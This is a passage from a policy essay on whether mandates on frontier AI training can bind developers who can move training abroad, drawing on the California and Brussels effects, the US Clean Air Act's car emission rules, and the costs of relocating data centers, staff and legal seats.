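# Market access and relocation: can a mandate on frontier AI training bind developers who can move?

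## When can a government bind a producer who is able to move?

A mandate is a legal requirement that a product or activity meet a standard before it can be sold or carried out. Governments use mandates for food, medicines, aircraft and cars, and can enforce them against foreign companies because those companies want the country's customers. This power to shut a producer out of a market it wants is called market access leverage. It worked on carmakers under the US Clean Air Act, whose emission standards covered every new car sold in the country, wherever it was built. It is less clear whether it would work on developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, because a developer can train a model in one country and sell its services in another.

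An inspector can measure the exhaust of a sedan at any point as it is shipped from a Japanese factory to a buyer in Ohio. An AI model is a file of numbers. Its developer might train it in Malaysia, keep a head office in San Francisco and send text responses to the Ohio buyer from servers in Virginia. If a mandate governs that text, the developer is in much the same position as the carmaker. If it governs the training, for instance by requiring safety tests at set points before the run may continue, the regulated activity and the paying customer can be on different continents.

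### How a frontier model comes about

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the making of a general-purpose model as a series of stages, which overlap in practice and sometimes involve different companies. Developers start by collecting and cleaning a very large amount of text, images and other material. In pre-training, the model processes this material while an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections in its network to reduce its errors. These connection strengths, called weights, are the product of the run. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, which some developers own and others rent. In post-training, developers refine the model with further examples and with rewards for good outputs. This takes less computing power than pre-training but a great deal of human labor.

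The developer can then use the model internally, either before releasing it or without ever releasing it. It can serve the model over the internet, keeping the weights on servers it controls while customers send requests. Or it can publish the weights, making the model open-weight, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it.

Pre-training depends more than any other step on a particular kind of site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that the largest site of 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, will have capacity equal to 1.4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips; the leading sites of mid-2024 had about 100,000. But the developer need not be near the site. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a supercomputer's location does not determine who uses it, since many owners rent out their machines remotely. Once training ends, the weights are a file that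 the developer can copy to servers in another country.

Chinese companies already train models abroad and run them at home. Alibaba and ByteDance train their latest language models in South-East Asian data centers, according to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* adds that the finished model can later run on Chinese-made chips in China. People in the data center business told the magazine Caijing that many Chinese AI firms had settled on this arrangement as a compromise, and it has a four-character Chinese name meaning roughly "train outside, run inside" (*中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, August 2026). These companies went abroad to reach chips that US export rules kept out of China, not to avoid a safety mandate. Their example therefore shows that training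 and service can happen in different countries, but not how burdensome a rule would have to be before a developer moved its training.

### Four hooks

A law needs some fact that brings a developer under it, which lawyers call a jurisdictional hook. For AI training, there are four possible hooks.

| Hook | What it depends on | What a firm would have to move to escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Site-based | Training physically takes place in the country | The training run |
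| Deployment-based | Someone sells, offers or uses the model in the country | Its customers, which it cannot move; it can only give them up |
| Developer-based | The company has its seat or does business in the country | Its legal seat, and perhaps its staff and operations |
| Compute-based | The government controls the chips, data centers or cloud services that the training needs | Its supply of computing power, to sources outside that control |

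One statute can use several of these hooks at once. The deployment-based hook is the most similar to the rule on cars, but it has a gap that the rule on cars did not have, because a developer that uses a model only internally loses no customers if that model is barred from the market.

Governments do use the compute-based hook, though it is the least familiar of the four. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reported an American rule of this kind in November 2026. The rule covers machines outside both the United States and China, so Washington's hold comes from the chips rather than the place of training or sale. Days earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), Chinese companies had been trying to rent Nvidia-powered capacity abroad because they expected tighter restrictions. Firms in this business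 evidently watch for new rules and rearrange their computing in advance.

### The California effect

Social scientists worked out much of the theory of mobile producers long before frontier AI models existed. The usual fear was a race to the bottom, in which governments weaken their rules to keep businesses from leaving. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan 2002) traces the model for it to American company law. A corporation could take its charter from any state and do business in all the others, so states competed for charters by offering managers favorable terms, and Delaware attracted the most.

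David Vogel's 1995 book *Trading Up* described the opposite movement and named it the California effect. A rich jurisdiction with a large market sets a strict standard, and firms elsewhere must meet it to sell there. Once they have paid to comply, they would rather make one product than two, and they have a reason to lobby for the same standard at home, where it will burden competitors who have not yet adapted.

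From the research that followed, Vogel and Kagan draw four conditions under which this is most likely. The strict jurisdiction's market should be large relative to the laxer one's, and its standards should be clearly stricter. The cost of changing should be low compared with the value of access. And the rule should concern the product, because rules about how a factory makes it tend not to spread.

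That last condition is a problem for a mandate on training. Vogel and Kagan quote the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, who points out that a steel bar from a dirty furnace is indistinguishable from one made with the best emission controls, so buyers have no reason to care how it was made and producers have no reason to change. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, tested the wider claim on state-level figures for 1977 to 1994. They found that California, despite its leadership on car exhaust, had at best a minor influence on what other states' industries spent on cutting pollution overall.

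The steel case applies only partly to AI. Some training practices change the finished model in ways a tester could detect, such as by making it refuse to help with a weapon. Other practices leave no trace in the model. For example, nobody can tell from a model's answers whether its developer guarded the weights against theft during training.

Governments can get around the steel problem by making the production process a condition of sale. The European Community did this with a fur ban aimed at leg-hold traps. The threat to their exports led Canada and the United States to tighten their trapping practices, Canada more than the United States. The Community tried something similar with beef from cattle treated with hormones, but the United States kept its rules and gave up an important export market. Vogel and Kagan, drawing on work by Sebastian Princen, attribute the different outcomes to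 cost, since changing the traps was cheap compared with changing the beef industry.

### The Brussels effect and its five conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, extended the idea from California to the European Union. In *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford (2012) argued that the EU exports its rules without treaties or threats because companies want its customers. The effect is de facto when firms voluntarily apply EU rules everywhere, and de jure when other governments copy those rules into law. In *Exporting Standards*, Bradford (2014) sets out five conditions that must all hold for the effect to occur.

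The first condition is market size, measured by the jurisdiction's share of a particular producer's sales. The EU's directive on scrapped vehicles, which covers recyclable parts and toxic metals, made almost no difference to American carmakers, who sold virtually nothing in Europe, but Korean and Japanese carmakers with a strong European business adapted. The second condition is regulatory capacity, which means the expertise to write workable rules and the authority to punish violators, up to excluding them from the market. Third, the jurisdiction must prefer strict rules, because a firm that answers to several regulators can satisfy them all by meeting the strictest one's requirements. The remaining two conditions are inelastic targets and non-divisibility.

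A standard is non-divisible when a firm cannot practically confine its compliance to the strict market. The obstacle can be legal, as when the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell and the two American companies could not merge in America alone. It can also be technical, or economic if a second production line costs more than it saves. Where dividing is easy, the standard does not spread. A foreign company in Europe gives its European staff the working hours that European law requires and keeps its own terms at home. Bradford notes that carmakers also fit different technology for different emission standards, though they still obey each standard where they sell. Non-divisibility affects how far the compliant product spreads beyond the border, while the other four conditions determine whether a rule binds at all. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect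 and Artificial Intelligence*, expected parts of the EU's AI rules to spread in this way, but Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that they will.

### Consumers stay and capital leaves

For a producer who can move, the most important condition is an inelastic target, Bradford's term for anything a government regulates that cannot move. Bradford (2021) writes in *The European Union in a globalised world* that "consumers are not mobile". Europeans will keep buying their food in Europe however strict the food rules become, so an exporter either meets those rules or loses all its European customers.

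Capital is different because a corporation can choose where to incorporate and list its shares, and a shipping company can choose the flag its vessels fly. Bradford argues that some companies would incorporate elsewhere if the EU set a very high common corporate tax, and that trading could move to other financial centers if it taxed financial transactions. Scholars disagreed about whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules for companies listed in the United States, had raised standards abroad or driven foreign listings away.

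The hooks in the table differ in the same way. A training run is like the ship's flag, at least for a developer who can find enough chips in another country, while a chatbot's users are like the European shoppers. The same company is therefore an elastic target for a rule based on where it trains its models and an inelastic one for a rule based on where it deploys them. A legislature that wants to influence training has some choice between the two.

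A government can even attach a rule to something that cannot move, such as an airport, and have the rule cover conduct far away. Bradford's best example is the EU's emissions trading scheme for aviation, which required airlines to hold permits for the whole of every flight that landed at a European airport. Only 9 percent of the emissions between San Francisco and London arise in EU airspace, yet the airline owed permits for all of them. An airline could in theory have shortened the regulated leg by stopping on an Atlantic island, but the flight would have been slower and fewer people would have booked it. Other governments objected fiercely, and although the legal design was sound enough, the EU soon lost the political will to enforce it and suspended the requirement for flights to and from countries outside Europe.

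A producer that can move may also choose to stay. The studies that Vogel and Kagan review found that environmental rules had little effect on where firms put their factories, mainly because compliance was a modest part of total cost. They cite Debora Spar and David Yoffie, who argue that firms drive standards down only when four conditions hold together: the products or key inputs are much the same everywhere, rules differ a lot between countries, little money is sunk in the existing site, and moving is cheap. Most industries don't meet all four. A developer with its own data center has sunk a lot of money into it, as a steelmaker has in its mill. A developer that rents its chips has much less holding it in place, so the evidence from factories may be a poor guide to what it would do.

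### A worked example

In an invented example, a developer earns 100 a year before regulatory costs, 20 of it in the country that passes a mandate and 80 elsewhere. Training all its models to the new standard would cost 5. Making a compliant model for the regulated market and a noncompliant one for everywhere else would cost 6. Moving the training site abroad would cost 3.

Suppose the mandate covers every model sold in the country, wherever it was trained. Complying everywhere leaves the developer with 95, making a separate version leaves 94, and withdrawing from the market leaves 80. Moving the training site leaves only 92 (100 − 3 − 5), because the model would still have to meet the standard. So the developer complies everywhere, and customers in other countries get the safer model too. This is the Brussels effect, and it occurs here only because complying everywhere leaves the developer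 1 better off than making a separate version. If the separate version cost 4 instead of 6, the developer would make one, and foreign customers would get the less safe model.

If the same standard applies only to training inside the country, complying still leaves the developer with 95, but moving leaves it with 97. The developer moves and keeps earning its 20 from the regulated market. The government loses the data center and does not get the safeguard.

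If the cost of complying with the rule on sales rises to 25, the developer withdraws, because complying leaves it with 75 and withdrawing still leaves it with 80. A mandate that held up training for many months might well cost the developer 25 in lost business.

Let *c* be the cost of the cheapest way to comply, *R* the income from the regulated market and *m* the cost of moving the training site. A rule on sales binds the developer as long as *c* < *R*, but a rule on the training site does so only as long as *c* < *m*. With these numbers, the sales rule can impose a cost of up to 20 and the site rule a cost of up to 3.

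The ceiling of 20 can fall or rise. Bradford observes that an exporter depends less on a market that regulates it if it can divert its sales elsewhere. If the developer could recover 8 of the lost 20 by using its idle chips to serve customers abroad, withdrawal would leave it with 88, and the ceiling would fall to 12. The ceiling would rise if an ally that is also worth 20 adopted the same mandate. Leaving both countries would bring the developer down to 60, so it would rather pay the 25 and keep 75. However grave the harm that a standard would prevent, a country worth 20 to a developer cannot use access to its market to make that developer spend 25.

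## Why could carmakers not escape US emissions rules by building abroad?

The Clean Air Act put its main restriction on selling and importing cars. Section 7522 of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* forbids a manufacturer to sell a new car, offer it for sale or deliver it into commerce without a certificate of conformity, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues to confirm that a model meets the emission standards. The same clause forbids anyone to import a new car without one. A Toyota built in Japan therefore needed the same certificate as a Chevrolet built in Michigan to be sold in Ohio.

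Until 1970, the clause also prohibited manufacturing noncompliant cars for sale. That year Congress removed this prohibition and widened the ban on imports, which had applied only to cars brought in for sale or resale. Congress had in effect dropped a site-based prohibition and kept a deployment-based one, so nothing in the clause depended on where the factory stood. A carmaker that moved its assembly line to Mexico would still have faced the ban on sale, and its cars would also have had to pass a border check.

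The government must refuse entry to a new car without a certificate. It may release the car to the importer provisionally, for instance against a bond, so that the importer can bring it up to standard. Once a refusal is final, the importer normally has ninety days to export the car. If the car is still in the country after that, the government disposes of it, but may not let it reach an American buyer.

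The act does not fully exempt cars built in the United States purely for export. If the destination country's emission standards differ from the American ones, the cars must meet the destination's standards instead. An American factory could therefore build to a looser standard for a country that had one, so carmakers had no reason to move plants abroad to serve foreign customers more cheaply. Because of the import ban, they had no reason to serve Americans from abroad either.

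Other clauses help enforce the certificate requirement by making manufacturers keep records, run tests and admit inspectors, and by forbidding anyone to knowingly disable a car's emission controls after its sale. The EPA can grant exemptions for purposes such as research and national security.

### The 1970 standards

Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, call the standards behind the certificate technology-forcing, meaning that they demanded performance existing technology could not yet deliver. Carmakers had to cut hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) and carbon monoxide by 90 percent from their 1970 levels by 1975, and nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog, by 90 percent from their 1971 level by 1976. The government let the companies choose how to meet these limits.

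| Pollutant | Limit set in 1970 (grams per mile) | Original deadline | Deadline after the 1977 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1981, with the limit relaxed to 1.0 |

The carmakers campaigned hard against the standards and won relief several times, as the last column shows. In 1973 the government set weaker interim limits for 1975 models, and in 1977 Congress postponed the full cuts again.

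To meet even the interim limits, carmakers began in 1975 to fit catalytic converters, which treat exhaust chemically before it leaves the tailpipe. In 1981 they moved to a more advanced type that handles all three pollutants. The EPA later estimated that a 90 percent cut had cost about $746 a car. That was far less than the price of a car, so once the technology existed, a company with substantial American sales had no reason to leave the US market.

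### Honda's CVCC engine

Honda, a foreign company that had only recently started making cars, built the first car to pass the 1975 standards. According to *Introducing the CVCC*, Honda's own history of the project, ten of its engineers formed a group to study air pollution in the summer of 1965 because the company expected to export cars. They began by collecting information on American pollution law. They had so little equipment that at first they could measure only carbon monoxide.

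Honda's engineers wanted an engine that burned its fuel more completely. Petrol needs about 14.7 parts of air to one part of fuel to burn fully. Ordinary engines of the time used a mixture with more fuel, because a thinner one burned unsteadily, and the surplus came out of the exhaust as pollution. Honda added a small second chamber to each cylinder. Combustion started there and sent a jet of flame through a nozzle into the main chamber, where it made the gas swirl and burn faster. The engine could then run steadily on about twenty parts of air to one of fuel. Honda named it CVCC, for Compound Vortex Controlled Combustion. It needed no catalytic converter, and a manufacturer could adapt an existing engine by replacing part of the cylinder head, and keep its factory.

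In December 1972 the EPA tested three cars with the new engine at its laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Honda did not yet make a car big enough for the engine, so its engineers had installed it in Nissan bodies. One of the cars had already covered 50,000 miles, the distance over which a car had to keep meeting the standards, and it passed. Toyota soon bought a license for the technology, and Ford, Chrysler and Isuzu later did the same.

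After passing that test, Honda still needed a certificate for each complete car before it could sell it. A 1974 Civic with an ordinary engine did well in Honda's tests in Japan, then failed in Ann Arbor before passing on a second attempt. Engineers from both sides traced the discrepancy to a 350-meter difference in elevation, an altered set of rollers on Honda's test stand, and differences in how Japanese and American drivers used the gas pedal. Honda then reproduced the American test conditions in Japan. The 1975 Civic with the CVCC engine passed in November 1974, and Honda began shipping it to the United States.

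Honda had to meet EPA standards to sell cars in California, even if it built them in Suzuka. Its engineers were studying American law five years before Congress passed the 1970 standards, and they later rebuilt their test procedures around an American laboratory. A company history is likely to flatter the company, and access to the American market was not Honda's only motive. Japan was tightening its own pollution rules in the same years, and the founder, Soichiro Honda, saw the new standards as a chance to start level with older competitors.

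### Why the government gave way

On March 19, 1973, the EPA held a hearing in Washington on whether to keep the 1975 deadline. Only Honda and the company now called Mazda testified that they could meet it. Officials asked whether Honda could also supply engines to manufacturers such as General Motors. Tasku Date, who had helped lead the project, recalled that Honda was fully occupied with its own cars and could not supply a company of that size. The government postponed the deadline.

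Enforcing the deadline would have let two small Japanese companies sell cars and barred almost everyone else, including all the Detroit carmakers. A government can credibly threaten to shut out one producer among many, but it can hardly shut out the producers of most of the country's cars, because buyers would have little choice and domestic plants would sit idle. Honda attributes the postponement to what the industry could manage, and Lee and colleagues mention the carmakers' opposition. Neither attributes it to a fear of layoffs. Still, a large domestic employer has leverage that a newcomer like Honda lacked, and it doesn't need to threaten to move abroad if enforcing the rule would itself stop its assembly lines.

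The delays may also have corrected an unreasonable timetable, since one successful engine in a small car did not prove that the whole industry could convert its production in two years. Both explanations fit the evidence, and the looser limit on nitrogen oxides suggests that Congress had come to doubt the target as well as the date. Whatever the reason, the carmakers got the rule relaxed for every company, and none of them escaped it by moving a factory.

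### Patents by American and foreign firms

Lee and colleagues used patents as a measure of invention to look for an industry-wide response to the standards. They identified 2,098 US patents on automotive emission controls that firms had applied for between 1970 and 1998. They searched the patent office's database by keyword and again by patent class, then read the abstracts to remove unrelated inventions, such as catalysts for power plants. They dated each patent by its application because the time the office takes to grant one varies.

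To measure how strict the rules were, Lee and colleagues used official estimates of what emission control devices cost per car. They then used a statistical model to estimate how the number of patents varied with that cost in each of seven periods. They controlled for the total number of car patents, so that a general boom in automotive invention would not look like a response to regulation. To compare countries, they grouped the patents of six leading American firms: General Motors, Ford and four suppliers. They tested whether this group's patenting rose with the strictness of the rules even after allowing for the patenting of foreign firms.

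Patenting rose sharply in the early 1970s and began to fall mid-decade, at about the time the government was postponing its deadlines. Firms took out fewer than fifty patents a year until the late 1980s, when there were no new federal standards, and patenting rose again as stricter standards arrived in the 1990s. Lee and colleagues conclude that the standards induced innovation and that American firms became more innovative relative to their foreign rivals.

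Honda was the first to pass the EPA's test, but as Honda acknowledges, catalytic converters and electronic fuel injection eventually replaced its engine. The industry settled on a technology in which American suppliers were strong. The American group included Engelhard and Corning, which supplied parts for converters.

Every firm that wanted American customers faced the same standards, so the study can compare home firms with foreign ones but cannot show what carmakers would have done without the mandate. Patents are also an imperfect measure, because companies do not patent every invention and many patents are worth little. Nor do patent counts measure sales, and Japanese carmakers took a growing share of the American market during these decades. The list of the fifteen firms with the most patents may tell us as much about leverage as the comparison does. It includes Toyota, Nissan, Honda,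 Bosch and Siemens, all of which invested in meeting a standard written by a foreign government.

The result bears on the common objection that strict mandates handicap domestic producers. If home firms learn to comply early, they may instead gain an advantage when other countries adopt similar rules. The United States had both a large domestic market and real influence over regulation elsewhere, which earlier theoretical work cited by Lee and colleagues suggests are necessary for this to happen.

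### California's waiver

American carmakers had to satisfy a second regulator at home, California. In 1967 Congress barred the states from setting emission standards for new cars, because manufacturers feared a patchwork of rules. It made an exception for California, which had begun its own efforts a decade before the federal government. Senator George Murphy told Congress that the state would act as "a testing agent for various types of controls". The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts this history in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (September 2026).

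California must ask the EPA for a waiver for each set of standards and must determine that the standards are, taken together, at least as protective as the federal ones. The EPA can refuse only if that determination is arbitrary, if California has no "compelling and extraordinary conditions" that require separate standards, or if the standards conflict with federal requirements on matters such as feasibility and lead time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025), the state has received more than 100 waivers, and the EPA has turned down a request in full only once.

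Since 1977 other states have been free to choose California's standards over the federal ones, provided they copy them exactly and give manufacturers two years' notice. Because the copies must be exact, carmakers never have to build a third kind of car. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia have adopted at least some of the standards. California's air regulator estimates that the states following them account for 39.7 percent of the country's new cars and other light vehicles, and 25.4 percent of its new heavy ones. A carmaker that refused to comply therefore stood to lose about two-fifths of the national market for light vehicles, rather than California's share alone.

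States that follow California's emissions rules enforce them by controlling sale and registration, since they have no customs service to turn cars back at their borders. In New York, a dealer can sell a new car, and a resident can register one, only if it has California certification. The state therefore checks new cars bought elsewhere when their owners apply for license plates.

The standards also spread into federal law. The first federal emission limits came mostly from California. In 1988 the state required new cars to have on-board diagnostic systems, which monitor the emission controls, and Congress required them nationwide two years later. The EPA's 1999 standards closely resembled those California had adopted the year before.

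In the late 1990s carmakers agreed to a stricter standard than the law required. The EPA offered them the National Low Emission Vehicle program, which adapted California's rules for the northeastern states from the 1999 model year and for the whole country from 2001. Joining was optional, but the program bound a company that joined just as any other federal standard would. Lee and colleagues report that the manufacturers accepted because the EPA promised them stable rules and brought the federal and Californian standards into line. Carmakers were evidently willing to meet a stricter standard to avoid answering to two different regulators. David Vogel named this spread of stricter standards the California effect, though in this case it took a federal agency to broker it.

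### The repeals of 2025 and 2026

California's leverage has always depended on permission from the federal government, which has been withdrawing it since 2025. Congress first canceled three waivers. One covered the most ambitious rule, which required electric vehicles to make up 35 percent of new cars sold in the state in 2026 and all of them by 2035 (Jones Day, *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues*, 2025). The other two covered electric trucks and nitrogen oxides from heavy vehicles.

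Congress voted to cancel the three waivers under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets a simple majority cancel a recent agency rule without the 60 Senate votes that most bills need. The EPA had always maintained that waivers were not rules, but in February 2025 it reclassified these three as rules and sent them to Congress. President Trump signed the resolutions cancelling them on June 12. General Motors, Toyota and other carmakers had lobbied for relief from California's regulations, as Shepardson (2026) reports in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules to Congress*.

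California and ten other states sued on the day of the signing, arguing that Congress had no power to use the act against waivers. The Climate Litigation Database's docket for *California v. United States* shows mostly procedural disputes since then, including one over which industry groups could join the case, which an appeals court ruled on in July 2026. The suit was still pending in September.

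In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, one from 2009, and in July it sent another two. California sued again. On September 2 Judge Beryl Howell issued a preliminary injunction covering the first four and ordered the EPA to restore the situation as it was before June. She found that the agency could not call the waivers rules when reporting to Congress and then deny responsibility for the consequences in court. Lawmakers had been preparing to vote in September. The EPA told Inside Climate News that it was considering an immediate appeal (*Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California's Vehicle Pollution Standards*).

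Federal limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles have also ended. In February 2026 the EPA repealed all of them, together with the 2009 finding that these gases endanger public health, according to Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026). The agency now argues, among other legal grounds, that greenhouse gases from cars are not "air pollution" under the Clean Air Act. Harvard EELP's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) examines these grounds. The repeal took effect on April 20, according to Chemnick's *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts* (2026). States, health advocates and industry groups have challenged it in the federal appeals court in Washington. The EPA regulated carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and other conventional pollutants under separate standards.

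The companies that sought relief from California's rules went to Congress, much as their predecessors did when they sought delays in the 1970s. Toyota, a foreign company, and General Motors, an American one, were on the same side. Control of a market can force a producer to obey a rule, but it does not stop the producer from working to have the rule repealed. A repeal under the Congressional Review Act can also be hard to undo. Shepardson reports that if the administration prevails, California would lose its power over tailpipe emissions indefinitely, and a future president could not easily restore it.

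### What made the leverage work

The Clean Air Act regulated a physical product, so an inspector in Ann Arbor could test a Civic without knowing how Honda had built it. The EPA therefore did not have to supervise factories in other countries, and companies could choose between a catalytic converter and a new kind of engine.

Cars are also large, so a manufacturer cannot secretly sell the thousands it would need to evade the rule on any scale. Each import must enter through a port or a land crossing, where officials can hold it until they see a certificate. Cars from domestic plants go through dealers, and nearly all cars then need license plates.

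Finally, the harm occurred where the cars were sold. Smog forms in the cities where people drive, and nearly all cars sold in the United States are driven there. A ban on selling dirty cars in the United States therefore covered nearly all the new cars that would pollute American air. Congress could let factories build to looser standards for export because a car in Brazil did not pollute the air in Los Angeles.

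That match between market and harm weakened when regulators turned to greenhouse gases. Carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever a car emits it, so an American mandate could prevent only the damage from cars sold in America. The government had as much power over carmakers as before, but using it protected Americans less. A mandate on frontier AI would have the same weakness if a model sold only in other countries could still harm people in the United States.

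## What would a developer have to move to take frontier training out of reach?

A developer could escape a mandate that applied only to training inside a country by training somewhere else, whereas moving a factory did not help carmakers. The developer could run the training job in a foreign data center, transfer its researchers, or move its legal seat. These can already be in different countries. For example, Google DeepMind has its head office in London, its parent company is in California, and Google runs data centers on several continents.

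### Sending the run to a foreign data center

To train abroad, a developer sends over its code and training data, then copies the weights back when the run ends. These transfers take little time compared with the run, which lasts weeks or months. The developer can also leave the model there and serve American customers with little added delay. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York and about four times as long to reach Tokyo, while a model needs some ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer.

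The main difficulty in moving frontier training is finding the chips. An ordinary data center cannot house them, because a single rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a normal rack, and needs liquid cooling. Few suitable sites are idle. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a 100-megawatt site full of recent chips brings in nearly $200 million a month, which gives its owner a strong reason to keep it in use. A developer that already rents a large foreign cluster, as Alibaba and ByteDance do, can move its next training run there almost immediately. A developer without one must outbid existing customers or wait for someone to build a new site.

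Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. In May 2025, the country had about three-quarters of the computing performance in the world's AI clusters, and China had 15 percent, according to Epoch AI. The five largest data centers in Epoch AI's current database are all American.

| Data center | Owner | Power for computing equipment (megawatts) | Capacity (equivalent number of H100 chips) |
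|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

The database lists 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts its coverage at 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent, and most of the listed sites are in the United States. Counting its entries would therefore exaggerate the American share. A site as large as Colossus 2 is harder to miss because its cooling equipment shows up in satellite images. The largest foreign sites that researchers have examined are much smaller. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about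 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to a report listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### Building a site in the Gulf or Europe

If the chips are not already abroad, the developer or the company that rents it computing capacity has to put them there. Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that a data center costs about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. At that rate, a foreign copy of Colossus 2 would cost roughly $55 billion. The developer could in principle save much of that by shipping its existing hardware to a new building, but the chips would generate no revenue in transit and would still need a site with enough power.

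The American sites that Epoch tracked took, or were expected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt. For a smaller, 100-megawatt site, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated the time from project approval to first operation at 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These estimates exclude early planning and the further year or so that a site of this size needs to reach full capacity. The main cause of delay is connecting to the electricity grid, which is why many American developers start with their own gas turbines.

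The Emirates look like the obvious destination because officials there can direct state-owned utilities to put AI sites first, and OpenAI is planning a large data center, Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi. But the estimate of 22 months doesn't account for the war with Iran. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain, and its military has publicly threatened Stargate UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of insurance against war damage in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. The Gulf states also have less electricity to draw on. Together they generated about 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, compared with 4,300 in the United States.

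Europe is safer but has little capacity. The European Union held less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025, and Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined appear to have less computing power than New Carlisle. France and the Emirates are pursuing a joint venture of more than $30 billion, and the EU has promised several "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in building them in June 2025, but a year later no construction had begun. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, assumes that most of the extra capacity from a decision in 2026 would come online in 2030 or 2031.

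If a developer stopped to build in Europe, the data center capacity it had to match would also keep growing in the meantime. Epoch finds that the record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that pace continued, the record would grow about eighteenfold in the 42 months that a German project takes to get from approval to first operation.

### What the delay is worth

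Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model that can be used to estimate roughly how much regulation a data center's owner would accept before preferring another country. Their representative American site is worth about $10 billion over its life. A one-year delay in opening lowers that value by $543 million, compared with $441 million if electricity prices double and $338 million if the site loses typical state tax breaks. Computing equipment makes up most of the budget and costs about the same everywhere, so differences in wages and land prices matter little.

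In the model's ranking of ten countries by their appeal to data center investors, the United States comes second to the Emirates. A mandate that held up every new American data center for a year could drop it to fifth, behind Finland, India and Canada as well. A mandate on training alone would probably cost less, because the owner could use the chips to serve existing models while a training run waited for approval. The cost could be higher for a developer racing its rivals, since the model leaves out the advantage of having a better AI system first.

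The gap between countries is small, which makes it hard to explain why so few developers have left. Before the war, a site in the Emirates came out 3.5 percent ahead of one in the United States in the model, yet most of the computing power was still American. Existing sites, political risk and the size of the largest projects presumably keep developers where they are, and these effects are hard to estimate from a model of one 100-megawatt building. Phillips-Robins and colleagues trust the trends more than any single figure.

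Moving a training run abroad avoids only the rules that depend on where training takes place. Regulators can still reach the developer through its customers at home, its legal seat there and, in most cases, its supply of American chips.

### Moving the researchers

A developer's researchers can direct a training run in Abu Dhabi from San Francisco. The developer would have to move them only if a country's law covered the work of developing a model, wherever the computers were, or reached any company with staff in the country. Moving them would remove one reason for calling the company a local developer, but the law would still reach the company if it kept its legal seat or its customers there.

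The main harm to a developer that relocates is losing the employees who refuse to move. Offices and visas take months to arrange and cost little compared with a $55 billion data center, but a researcher who wants to stay in San Francisco can find another employer within a few miles. A company that lost a large part of its team this way might fall behind even if its computers kept running throughout the move.

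Manus, a start-up founded in China that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters and about 40 core technical staff to Singapore in mid-2025. It dismissed most of its other employees in China. Manus built its product on other companies' models, so it had no training cluster to move. It was still within the Chinese government's reach after the move, and Chinese authorities opened a review after Meta agreed to buy the company in December 2025.

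### Moving the legal seat

Changing a company's legal seat can be quick. In April 2024 Tesla's board asked shareholders to approve a move from Delaware to Texas, which they did in June, and the company did not have to move a factory. Moving the seat out of the country is harder, partly because of tax. If a company's former shareholders own at least 80 percent of its new foreign parent, and the group does little business in the parent's home country, American tax law generally still treats the parent as American.

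A developer can escape a law that regulates developers by moving its headquarters or place of incorporation abroad only if the law depends on where those are. A law that covers any company doing business in the country would still apply to a developer that moved but kept doing business there. Dan Toma, a business consultant, argues in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (2026) that an American AI company that moved its offices, staff and headquarters to Europe would still depend on American chips and cloud providers. A government that controlled either could still put pressure on the company.

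### What factories did

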